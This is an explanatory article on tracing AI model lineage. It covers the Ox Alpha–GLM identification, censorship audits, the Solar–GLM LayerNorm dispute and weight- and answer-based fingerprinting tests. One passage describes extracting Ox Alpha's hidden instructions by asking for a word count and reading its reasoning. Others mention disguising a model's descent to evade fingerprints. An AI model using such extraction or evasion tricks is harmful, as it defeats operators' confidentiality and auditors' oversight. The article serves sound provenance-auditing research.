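Several of the other clues concern the servers. Temperature, T, controls how random a model's answers are. The model gives each possible next token i a score sᵢ, and the service picks tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(sᵢ/T). If the only two possible tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2. The formula works for any positive T, so any upper limit on T is the host's choice.

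Ox Alpha's host accepted no temperature setting above 1.0. The Next Web reports that this maximum matches Zhipu's documented range and rules out Google, OpenAI and xAI, but any of those three could have set a lower maximum for an anonymous test. Anthropic also fits, because its API has used the same maximum.

Like the GLM-5 reasoning models, Ox Alpha did not let users switch off its reasoning, the text a model generates before its answer. The settings it accepted were a more distinctive clue. OpenRouter publishes these for each service, and 凤凰网 reported that Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 accepted almost the same reduced set. Earlier GLM models did not have this configuration, and GLM-5.3 had received it only two days before Ox Alpha appeared, which left little time for another company to copy it.

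The most specific clue was an error message about incorrect role information (the labels that mark who wrote each message), which Ox Alpha and GLM models on Z.ai's own servers both returned. The error code, 1210, and the server's Chinese text also matched, according to 张 in *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”，使用量已达DeepSeek两倍以上*. Server software normally produces such a message before the request reaches the model, so the match is evidence of who runs the service. A company running downloaded GLM weights on its own servers would probably return a different error.

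The token counts connect the model to GLM, and the error message connects the servers to Zhipu. The temperature ceiling, the compulsory reasoning, the accepted settings and the error message would all follow from Zhipu running the servers, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Similarly, if an auditor finds the same oddity in several hosted assistants, a common host or filter could be the cause even if the models are unrelated.

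### The pattern of refusals

CTGT also tested how Ox Alpha handled politically sensitive questions. Its test, LineageEval, pairs 76 questions about China with similar neutral ones. Four AI judges score how censored the answers are, and the result is the average difference in score between the two sets. An earlier CTGT study, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), measured a gap of 45 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Ox Alpha's gap was 7.42, according to a summary of CTGT's report by the AI agent Foma (2026).

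Seven topics contributed 7.39 of the 7.42 points in the average gap, and 68 of the pairs contributed almost nothing. The gap on the few remaining pairs must therefore have averaged about 70 to 80 points. Ox Alpha answered questions on Xinjiang and Taiwan much as an American model would, but CTGT could not statistically distinguish it from DeepSeek V4 Flash on Xi Jinping and the government's legitimacy at home. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about this model if one asked only about Taiwan and the other only about Xi.

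Refusals like these suggest a Chinese maker, but they don't show which one. Five of Ox Alpha's answers opened with official Chinese state language, which CTGT treated only as supporting evidence because such language is common in Chinese post-training data. American models also give politically slanted answers. Fortune (2026) describes an audit that put 6,051 prompts covering 37 countries to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the country's main language than in English. A lack of refusals doesn't prove a purely American origin, because Yu and colleagues found that models trained on DeepSeek's answers did not pick up its censorship.

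The refusals might come from a separate filter rather than the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found that five Chinese chat services block material at several points, including the user's input, the model's output and web searches. Ox Alpha refused a question about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, then answered it in full when CTGT repeated it with identical settings. Either random sampling or an unreliable filter could explain the change.

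Now that the weights are public, anyone can run the same 76 pairs through the model on their own hardware. Refusals that persist come from the weights, while any that disappear probably came from the service or its hidden instructions. Access to the weights also allows other comparisons, such as tracing descent through the internal directions associated with refusals, which Xu and Sheng (2026) propose in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*.

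### Asking the model who made it

A model's own answer about its identity is weak evidence, partly because the host can dictate it. CTGT found that Ox Alpha's hidden instructions forbade it to reveal anything about its provenance. *Ox Alpha is GLM* reports extracting the instructions by asking the model how many words the previous message contained and reading its reasoning.

Even without instructions about its identity, a model's answer to who it is remains unreliable, because it has no record of how it was made. It produces a likely continuation based on its training data, which may include a scripted identity and many web pages where other chatbots introduce themselves. A model distilled from another can also pick up that model's name. A model also can't learn its name from text written before the name existed. Ox Alpha's knowledge extended to about November 2025, according to 凤凰网, nine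 months before anyone outside Zhipu had heard of it.

An unexpected name can still be a useful lead, as it was with Cursor's Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi, but these could have come from distillation alone. The base model was established when Cursor acknowledged it in March 2026, according to a Fortune (2026) article on Moonshot's later Kimi K3.

### Declared lineage

Developers who publish a model's weights can also declare its ancestry. On Hugging Face, a model normally comes with a model card that describes its training, intended uses and limitations. The card can include a machine-readable field, base_model, that names the model's parent or parents. The site uses this field to link models to their descendants, and distinguishes further training, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), merges and quantized copies (which store the weights less precisely to save memory).

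These entries are the publisher's own claims, and a publisher can leave the field empty or get it wrong. If each publisher independently had an 80% chance of filling it in correctly, only about half of all three-step chains of descent would be complete (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Names are no more reliable. While Ox Alpha was still anonymous, procrastiness created a Hugging Face page called *Ox Alpha* that had no weights and no connection to the developer. A notice on the page made this clear, but a program collecting models by name could easily have listed it as a release.

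Even a correct base_model entry records only which model's weights a model was derived from. Cisco (2026) uses the term "provenance entanglement" for the fact that a model may also use teacher models, synthetic data, reward signals and tokenizers from organisations in several countries. A developer can describe these in the text of the card, but the base_model field has no place for them. A product such as Composer 2, which customers use as a service without receiving the weights, doesn't have to come with a card.

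Zhipu's confirmation also does not fully establish the model's ancestry. The company describes GLM-5.3-Flash as the first natively multimodal model in the GLM-5 series, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*. That suggests a new pretraining run on text and images together, but Zhipu may still have reused weights from an earlier GLM model. An investigator can look for such reuse by comparing the published weights of the two models.

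## Testing for a shared base model in the Solar Open dispute

Investigators who have two models' weights can compare them number by number, but a dispute in South Korea in January 2026 showed that such a comparison can easily mislead. Upstage, one of five teams the government had chosen to build AI models from scratch, entered Solar Open 100B, a model with 100 billion weights. On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, accused Upstage of copying Zhipu's open model GLM-4.5-Air and training it further.

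Ko's evidence came from the LayerNorm weights in Solar and GLM. At several points in a language model, a normalisation step rescales the activations to a standard size and then multiplies each dimension by its own learned number. These multipliers are the LayerNorm weights, and they start training at about 1. Each list of them has 4,096 entries in both models. Ko compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives his result as 96.8% in certain parts of the model. The figure usually given is 0.99, which appears in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a later review by Ko's company, Sionic AI.

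Upstage answered within a day. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the similarity a statistical illusion and showed the model's training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to about 70 officials and people from the industry. On 3 January Ko apologised for going public before checking further.

### Why unrelated models can score 0.99

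Kim was right about the statistic. Take two unrelated lists of positive numbers, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The product of two matching entries averages 1 × 1 = 1, and the square of an entry averages 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The expected cosine is therefore about

1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

Nearly all of this score comes from the shared mean. If r is the correlation between the two lists, the cosine is about (1 + 0.01r) / 1.01, so it can only vary from about 0.98 when r = −1 to 1 when r = 1. For example, the lists (0.9, 1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1, 0.9) have a correlation of −1 but a cosine of 0.987.

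The remedy is to subtract each list's mean before computing the cosine, which gives the ordinary correlation r. Sionic AI did this for Solar and GLM and added two comparisons missing from the original claim, one with INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Phi-3.5-MoE, a separately built Microsoft model whose LayerNorm lists have the same length.

| Pair | Relation | Cosine | Correlation |
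|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 on average, 0.99 at the most similar layer | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Two unrelated lists of 4,096 entries typically have a correlation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, either positive or negative, so Solar and GLM are no more similar than chance would make them. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case layers had been copied to different positions. Layers with the same number had an average correlation of 0.013, and all other pairs averaged 0.011.

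INTELLECT-3's perfect score would mean little if its developer had frozen the LayerNorm weights during further training. Sionic AI found that training had adjusted them slightly, changing more than 90% of them in the first three layers but fewer than 10% from the fourteenth layer on. A single lightly trained derivative cannot show how far the correlation would fall after trillions of tokens of further training. Sionic AI therefore withdrew its inference from the 0.99 figure, but it did not declare the two models unrelated and said that LayerNorm weights alone cannot establish whether they are.

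Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker than its point about the cosine. Kim said that the LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004% of Solar and that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The percentage is correct (two lists in each of 48 layers come to about 393,000 numbers), but the claim about the remaining weights does not follow from it, because Ko had not compared them. A small part of a model can be good evidence of descent if it is distinctive enough.

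Kim also said that Solar's tokenizer shares only 41% of its vocabulary with the other model's, whereas tokenizers in the same family usually share more than 70%. The 80,000 shared entries are 41% of Solar's 196,000 but 53% of the other model's 150,000. A developer can also give an existing model a new tokenizer, so the difference is weak evidence about where the weights came from.

The logs and checkpoints were better evidence. If Solar had started from GLM's weights, its earliest checkpoint would resemble GLM more than any later checkpoint would. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry still put Upstage's entry through another round of verification.

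Huawei has denied a similar 2025 accusation about its model Pangu Pro MoE. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) argues that Huawei made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to build a larger one that uses only some of its parts for each token. The paper measures how widely the weights spread around their mean in each type of matrix, layer by layer, and finds very similar profiles in the two models. According to a survey, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), such profiles stay stable during training for attention weights, which belong to the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* calls an accidental match extremely unlikely and argues that the resemblance survived even Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training.

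A profile of this kind reduces millions of weights to one number per layer. Two developers with the same starting scheme and optimizer might produce similar profiles without sharing any weights. Two profiles that both rise with depth will also look alike, even if the models are unrelated. For one major group of weights, the baseline for independent models was a single pair, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B. One pair is too few to show how often separately trained models match, so the evidence supports an investigation but does not establish descent.

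### An exact test for shared weights

Both accusers lacked a way to work out how similar two models would look if neither descended from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) supplies one. Its null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. It treats everything else about training as fixed, including the data, the order of the batches and the recipe. Two models with independent starting weights therefore count as independent even if they learned from the same documents or one learned from the other's outputs. A positive result points to shared weights and not to any other upstream cause. The Korean project made much the same distinction. Kim said that a developer building from scratch may borrow ideas about architecture but not another model's trained weights.

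The test relies on the units inside a model having no natural order. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block with thousands of hidden units, each of which computes a number from the incoming activations. If two units swap places and keep their connections, the model's outputs stay the same. Random initialisation favours no position, and standard optimizers apply the same rule to every unit, so swapping the two units before training would leave them swapped afterwards and change nothing else. Every order of the units is therefore equally likely in a finished model.

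Investigators can use this to make their own null baseline. They measure how similar model A is to model B, shuffle A's units, measure again, and repeat this T times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles there are 100 versions of A. If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of coming first is exactly 1 in 100. If B descends from A, their units are still in the same order, and the original ranks above every shuffled copy.

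The p-value is exact because the shuffles reproduce what would happen by chance, and the test doesn't require collecting unrelated models first. The argument also requires assumptions about only one of the two models, so a developer can test another developer's model without trusting that developer's account of how it was trained. The argument fails if training treats units differently depending on how they are numbered, which Zhu and colleagues consider rare.

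The same reasoning shows the error in the Solar claim. Shuffling the 4,096 entries of a LayerNorm list changes neither its mean nor its spread. After any shuffle, GLM's list would still have a cosine of about 0.95 with Solar's, so the original score would not stand out from the shuffled ones. Sionic AI cites a separate check that used this kind of shuffle test.

Shuffling is slow if investigators want very small p-values, since a p-value of one in a million needs a million shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in A with a unit in B so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. It then checks whether the paired units have similar numbers, using Spearman's rank correlation:

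r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between the unit numbers in a pair. Suppose each model has five units, and units 1 to 5 in A pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in B. The squared differences add up to 2, so r is 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, five give a correlation at least this high, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04. If the partners are instead units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, r is −0.3, which is no sign of descent. In a layer with 10,000 units, chance correlations are typically around 0.01, so r = 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence of descent, and a standard formula gives the p-value without shuffling.

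Developers could shuffle the units of each layer separately without changing what the model computes, so for independent models the layers give independent p-values. Fisher's method combines these p-values by adding their logarithms. Two layers with p-values of 0.05 give a combined value of about 0.017, and weak evidence of descent in each of 32 layers can add up to very strong evidence.

### What the test found

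Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Six were base models, and the rest descended from them. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related and 141 are not. The fast test gave every related pair a tiny p-value, typically below 10⁻³⁰⁷, the smallest number the software could represent. For the unrelated pairs that the paper lists in detail, p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.98.

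The result held even for Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through another model and was trained on an additional 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Among larger models, the test confirmed that Miqu-70B, which had leaked from the French company Mistral, shares weights with Llama 2. It found no evidence that Llama 3.1 does (p = 0.57).

An exact test lets investigators choose the false-positive rate. A threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs. The related pairs have such low p-values that investigators could set the threshold at one in a billion and still detect them all. At that threshold, they could compare all 45 pairs among the ten assistants with almost no risk of a false match.

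Earlier researchers had rejected the plain distance between two models' weights as a sign of descent, because some related pairs are further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues compared each pair's distance with the distances from 99 shuffles, and this comparison reliably separated related pairs from unrelated ones.

They also trained two OLMo models with the same architecture and text, but with different starting weights and a different order of batches. The weight comparison gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82 at four checkpoints, so the shared data did not produce a false sign of shared descent. The last checkpoint came after 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of Llama 2's training, but this hardly matters for the exact tests because the argument about shuffling applies however long training lasts.

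### Different architectures and reused layers

The exact test requires two models of the same shape whose units nobody has reordered. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for models that differ in width or architecture. In many current models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, one of which gates the other. The test pairs the units of the two models by their gates, pairs them again by the other number, and measures whether the two pairings agree. If one model descends from the other, a unit's best match should be the same both times, even if the units have been reordered. If the models are unrelated, the two pairings should be largely independent.

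This version lacks a mathematical guarantee, but in practice it behaved like an exact test. The 141 unrelated pairs had scores spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and all related pairs scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷. For older models without gates, such as GPT-2, the researchers first trained a small gated network to imitate the block they wanted to test. A derivative of GPT-2 then scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while three unrelated pairs scored between 0.36 and 0.77.

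For the two OLMo models trained on the same text, the score fell at each successive checkpoint, from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. This may be chance, but the same decline would appear if the models were gradually learning some of the same units, because such units would match on both numbers. The even spread across 141 pairs of fully trained models suggests that this rarely causes false alarms. To make sure, someone would have to train two models on identical text for much longer.

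The second test can also locate shared weights within a model. Meta has said that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, or removing parts of it. Zhu and colleagues compared all 32 blocks of the larger model with all 28 of the smaller one and identified which blocks Meta had probably kept. They used a threshold of 0.0001, at which 896 comparisons would produce about 0.09 false matches on average. They could also identify which hidden units Meta had kept when it reduced the width of each block from 14,336 units to 8,192. These units were spread throughout the original block. They also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model of a different design, shared its embedding layer and some attention weights with Mistral-7B.

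Such a map would help the auditors of the ten assistants. If two assistants share only their first ten layers and the suspicious direction first appears in layer 20, common descent is a less convincing explanation, though the shared layers could still contribute to the direction. The tests do not show the order of descent. If two assistants share weights, one may derive from the other or both may derive from a third model, and the auditors would need release dates or company records to find out which.

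### Raw coordinates and aligned coordinates

These tests depend on whether matching units have the same number in both models. Two independently initialised models may both develop a unit that responds to German text, because both have to process German. It might be unit 17 in one model and unit 9,204 in the other, since training doesn't favour any particular position. A match between units with the same numbers, across thousands of units, therefore points to shared starting weights or to copying. Shared data or a common task can explain why both models have such a unit, but not why it has the same number in both.

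If investigators first search for the best alignment between the two models, they lose the information about position. The remaining similarity shows that the models compute similar things, which could equally result from common descent, shared data or convergent learning. The gate-based test also aligns the units, but it avoids most of this ambiguity by requiring two separate pairings to agree in detail.

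A match in raw coordinates is stronger evidence that two models are related than the lack of one is that they are unrelated, because a developer may have removed, reordered or combined units. But a match can be uninformative if it comes from something every position has in common, such as LayerNorm weights that all lie near 1.

Refusal vectors illustrate the difference. Xu and Sheng compute a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, take the direction of the difference in each layer, and average these directions across the middle layers. The result is a single vector for how the model represents a request it should refuse. Eight independently trained models had learned a similar distinction, but their vectors were nearly orthogonal in raw coordinates. The cosines for all 28 pairs were within 0.031 of zero, which is about what random directions in a space of 4,096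 dimensions would give.

The results were quite different for models descended from one base model. In seven model families, the vector of a quantized copy had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.99 with that of its base model. The cosine was 0.68 to 0.93 for fully fine-tuned versions (those given further training) and 0.67 to 0.79 for merges of several models.

Each of the ten auditors has already found a direction, so they can make such a comparison. If two assistants have activations of the same width and their directions have a cosine of 0.7, they almost certainly share a base model. A cosine of 0.01 would suggest independent starting weights. Each company would need to share only a few thousand numbers, rather than its full weights. The auditors would have to compute the directions with the same prompts at corresponding layers. They should also test a few unrelated directions, in case the assistants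 share a large component that affects every measurement, as the LayerNorm lists did.

### Comparing the fingerprints

Researchers have proposed many other fingerprints that an examiner can compute from a finished model. The fingerprints' error rates vary a good deal, partly because they measure different things and are tested on different models.

HuRef, a method from 2024, can compare models by the raw direction of all their weights or by quantities that stay the same when someone rearranges a model. For example, attention uses two of its weight matrices only through their product. Different pairs of matrices can have the same product, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, so HuRef compares the products. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reproduces HuRef scores for six derivatives of Llama 2. Vicuna scored above 0.99 on both measures, while WizardMath scored 0.999 on the products but only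 0.025 on the raw weights. WizardMath's weights had probably changed little, and a plausible reason for the low score is that the two lists of weights were not lined up correctly. After 500 to 700 billion tokens of further training, even the product scores of CodeLlama and Llemma fell to about 0.25.

*REEF* (2024) compares activations instead of weights. The examiner usually gives both models the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and makes a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of questions. The score, called centred kernel alignment, is the cosine between the two tables after centring. Differences in width and the order of units don't matter, because the tables contain only relations between questions.

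REEF scored all six Llama 2 derivatives at 0.99 or higher, including the two on which HuRef did poorly. But it discards the raw coordinates, so unrelated models that organise the prompts in a similar way also score high. When Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with seven unrelated models, the scores were 0.19 to 0.24 on TruthfulQA but 0.59 to 0.68 on film reviews, perhaps because nearly every language model separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. REEF therefore needs a separate baseline for each set of prompts.

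Results with the standard questions also vary. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) applied REEF to 14 models, a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of seven families. The scores of related and unrelated pairs overlapped, even after a correction for the measure's known upward bias. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF on 34 models and found an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, depending on which models were included. REEF ranked the true source first for 15 of 22 suspect models and among the top three for 21. In that study, Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.82, well below the 0.99 typical of Llama 2's descendants.

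Zhang and colleagues' own method, SELF, uses only the models' weights. It multiplies attention matrices together and computes the singular values and eigenvalues of the products, numbers that describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. Reordering the units doesn't change these numbers. SELF then measures the distance between two models' numbers and treats a distance below 24 as evidence of descent. Quantized and fine-tuned derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 were less than 21 away from their base models. One heavily pruned model was close to the limit, at 23.3. Ten unrelated models were all more than 34 away from both base models.

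SELF also linked three of DeepSeek's "distilled" models to the Qwen or Llama models they were built from, with distances below 5. DeepSeek had trained the three on outputs of its R1 model, but the result shows only where their weights came from. An examiner who relied on the word "distilled" could easily mistake it for evidence that the test had detected R1's influence.

The most direct comparison uses LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven base models. If the threshold allows 1% of unrelated pairs to pass as related, SELF catches 98% of the related pairs, HuRef's products 89% and REEF 63%. HuRef and SELF have practically the same AUC (0.987 and 0.986), so SELF's advantage is at the low false-positive rates that an accusation would require. SELF's overall accuracy of 99.6% is somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 partly for its performance on this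 collection. The unrelated models they list individually include no pair trained with the same recipe from different random weights, such as Zhu and colleagues' OLMo pair. Without that control, the comparison doesn't show how much a shared recipe alone would reduce the distance.

| Test | What it compares | Models tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | Whether matching hidden units have the same position | 21 models, 210 pairs | False-positive rate set in advance; missed none of 69 related pairs |
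| Zhu and colleagues, gate-based test | Whether two separate pairings of units agree | The same 210 pairs, plus some with other architectures | Behaved like an exact test, without a guarantee |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 65 models | Missed 11% of related pairs at 1% false positives |
| REEF | Which inputs produce similar activations | 65 models | Missed 37% at 1% false positives |
| SELF | Singular values and eigenvalues of attention weights | 65 models | Missed 2% at 1% false positives |
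| Refusal vectors | A direction in raw coordinates | 76 derivatives, 8 independent models | Named the right family for all 76; no false match in 28 unrelated pairs |

The perfect score for refusal vectors came from an easy test. Each of the 76 derivatives belonged to one of six families, and the method only had to choose the best match among the six, so a false positive could not occur. Xu and Sheng report that HuRef and REEF also scored 100% on 48 such derivatives, which shows that the task is easy compared with LeafBench. Their proposed cut-off of 0.2 for rejecting unrelated models produced no errors on 28 pairs, but that result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 10%. A pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 with its relatives, so the cut-off also leaves little margin against rejecting related models.

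These fingerprints are not equally reliable against someone trying to disguise a model's descent or fabricate a resemblance. In ordinary cases, the exact test gives the clearest answer if both models have the same shape, and the gate-based test is the next one to try if they do not. Both tests require the two models' weights, or a trusted third party who can hold them. Comparing the models' output probabilities is not a substitute. When Zhu and colleagues tried it, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two unrelated models did.

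## Judging descent from a model's answers

Companies that sell access to an assistant seldom share its weights, so investigators often have to look for signs of common descent in its answers. Wording is a poor guide, because new hidden instructions or a little further training can change how a model phrases the same answer. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) therefore compares the options that models choose on multiple-choice questions. The method's name comes from manuscript studies, in which scholars work out which copies of a text descend from which by looking for shared errors. An unusual error is stronger evidence than one that any copyist might have made.

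### Turning answers into regions

A question with four options leaves a model only four possible decisions, however it words its reply. All possible questions therefore fall into four regions, according to the option the model picks. If h(q) is the model's choice on question q, region d is the set

R_d = {q : h(q) = d}

Further training usually moves the borders between regions only a little, so a derivative should still make most of its parent's choices. The researchers tried this on 40 random questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. Qwen-2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version made the same choice on 32 of them. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, which belong to different lineages, agreed on 21. Agreement on random questions is some evidence of descent, but unrelated models also agree when both know the right answer.

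To get a clearer signal, the researchers look for questions that the source model (the one whose relatives they want to find) gets wrong in a stable and unusual way. They ask the source each of 3,000 MMLU questions four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter. A question qualifies only if the source picks the same wrong option in at least three of the four arrangements, which guards against a preference for one letter. The source must also give that option the highest average probability, since a narrow preference could easily flip after further training.

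The last condition is meant to exclude questions with a tempting wrong answer that many unrelated models choose. The researchers put the same questions to an unrelated background model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, and drop any on which it makes the source's mistake in half or more of the arrangements. They rank the rest, favouring questions where the source strongly prefers its wrong answer and Phi rarely chooses it. The fingerprint consists of the top 40 questions and the source's wrong answers to them.

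On questions chosen this way, Qwen-2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version agreed on 39 of 40. Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10, which is what guessing among four options would give. With 40 random questions and a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, the method finds only 14% of related pairs. Using only questions that the source gets wrong raises this to 44%, adding the other conditions raises it to 67%, and adding the ranking raises it to 88%.

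To score a suspect model, the researchers ask it the 40 questions in all four arrangements. The score is the fraction of the 160 answers that match the source's recorded choices. An unreadable answer counts as a mismatch. Because some models answer badly in some formats, the researchers test six formats on 100 other questions before scoring. They discard any format in which the model gives the same letter more than 70% of the time, then use the remaining format that produces the largest number of readable answers.

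The investigators need only text from the suspect, but they need the source's token probabilities to build the fingerprint. They can get these for any open model, though they would need the developer's help for a closed one.

### Results on 56 models

The main experiment used seven families of eight public models each. Each family had a pretrained model, its instruction-tuned version and six other derivatives, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled models. The researchers used the 14 pretrained and instruction-tuned models as sources and compared each with the other 55 models, giving 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. The test had an AUC of 0.967 and found 86 of the related pairs (87.8%) at a false-positive rate of 1%.

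The paper does not break these results down by type of modification, so the 12 missed pairs might involve mostly merges, mostly distilled models or a mixture. It splits the results only by type of source model. The test found 91.8% of the relatives of pretrained models and 85.7% of the relatives of instruction-tuned ones. A distilled model counts as related to the model that supplied its starting weights, not to its teacher.

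In another experiment, the researchers kept the weights fixed and changed how the seven instruction-tuned models were deployed. They created 11 variants of each, for example by telling the model to play Stephen Hawking, asking it to reason step by step, adding retrieved passages to the prompt or changing the temperature. With the 14 source models, this made 91 instances and 1,260 pairs. The AUC rose to 0.995, and the test detected 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. However, this experiment left out the merged, distilled and other heavily modified models, and many of its related pairs were the same weights under different instructions, so the higher scores don't mean that deployment changes make relatives easier to spot.

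Zhang and colleagues also ran four earlier methods on the 56 models:

- Model Provenance Testing, from Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, counts how often two models continue a text with the same token.
- LLMmap sends eight fixed queries and uses a trained network to compare the replies.
- LLMPrint, from Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, uses prompts optimised to make the source slightly prefer one word to another.
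- ZeroPrint, from Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, changes a few words in a prompt and measures how the meaning of the reply shifts.

The results depended heavily on prompt format. A pretrained model normally receives bare text, while a chat model receives the user's message inside a template, which may add hidden instructions. The template for Qwen2.5's chat models, for instance, includes a statement that the model is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it. The researchers tested every model in its recommended format, then again with bare text.

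| Method | AUC, recommended formats | Related pairs found at 1% false positives | AUC, bare text | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 88% | 0.965 | 90% |
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 19% | 0.988 | 82% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19% | 0.807 | 13% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10% | 0.652 | 4% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7% | 0.625 | 8% |

When the formats matched, Model Provenance Testing's AUC rose from near chance to the highest in the table. Stemma's advantage over it therefore comes mostly from using multiple-choice decisions, which hold up when the format changes. This matters a good deal for commercial assistants, because customers can rarely bypass the template. Even with matching formats, Stemma found more related pairs at the strict threshold. The comparison is unfair to LLMPrint, because the researchers optimised only 100 prompts for a fifth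 of the usual number of steps. They estimated that the full version would have taken more than 240 GPU-days.

Stemma also requires models that can answer multiple-choice questions reliably. A developer who knows that the questions come from MMLU could retrain a model to answer that test differently, and the researchers did not test the method against such evasion. They recommend private or mixed question sets as a defence, and say that nobody should accuse a developer based on a Stemma score alone.

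### Comparing a suspect with control models

No natural similarity cut-off separates a model's descendants from unrelated models. A lightly adjusted derivative may agree with its parent on nearly every prompt, while a heavily retrained one may agree on little more than half. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena therefore test whether the suspected derivative is more similar to its supposed parent than to control models, which have similar abilities but are not its ancestors.

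The prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Many continuations are plausible, so agreement is informative. (After "To be or not to", nearly every model would continue with "be".) Each model supplies its most probable next token. If f is the supposed parent, g the suspect and T the number of prompts, their similarity is

μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token) / T

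The investigators compute the same figure for the suspect and each control. They then use a z-test, a standard test for the difference between two proportions, to check whether μ is significantly higher than each control's figure. They classify the suspect as a derivative only if μ is significantly higher than all of them.

Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method to correct for testing against many controls. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to the largest, which must be below 0.05. If the parent is unknown, they find the most similar model among all candidates and controls. They name it as the parent only if it is a candidate and is significantly more similar than all the others.

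Suppose the suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 58% of prompts and with the closest control on 55%. With 1,000 prompts, the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the result is not significant. With 3,000 prompts at the same percentages, the p-value is about 0.01. More prompts let the investigators detect smaller differences, but a small difference may have a cause other than descent.

Nikolić and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested two collections of models from Hugging Face. The first had ten pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 derivatives. The second had 57 pretrained models with under 1 billion parameters, 383 known parent–child pairs and 148 models without a known relative. On the second collection, 500 prompts gave a precision (the share of named parents that were correct) of 95% and a recall (the share of real parents found) of 56%. With 2,000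 prompts, recall rose to 77% but precision fell to 92%. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90% across the two collections.

Recall can't rise much further, because the true parent was the most similar model for only 93% of derivatives in the first collection and 89% in the second. Precision was close to 100% when the investigators already suspected a particular parent, but the false parents in that experiment were random models, whereas a real investigator is more likely to suspect a model that resembles the true parent.

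The error rate depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included specialised models for fields such as medicine and programming. If all the controls are general models, two unrelated programming models will look like close relatives. Controls that descend from the supposed parent raise the baseline and hide a real relationship.

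Better prompts can reduce the number of queries needed. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 candidates for each prompt they needed and kept the one on which the known models disagreed most. Average agreement between pretrained models in the second collection fell from 33% to 6%, and 500 prompts then worked roughly as well as 3,000. Stemma selects unusual mistakes for a similar purpose.

### Other black-box fingerprints

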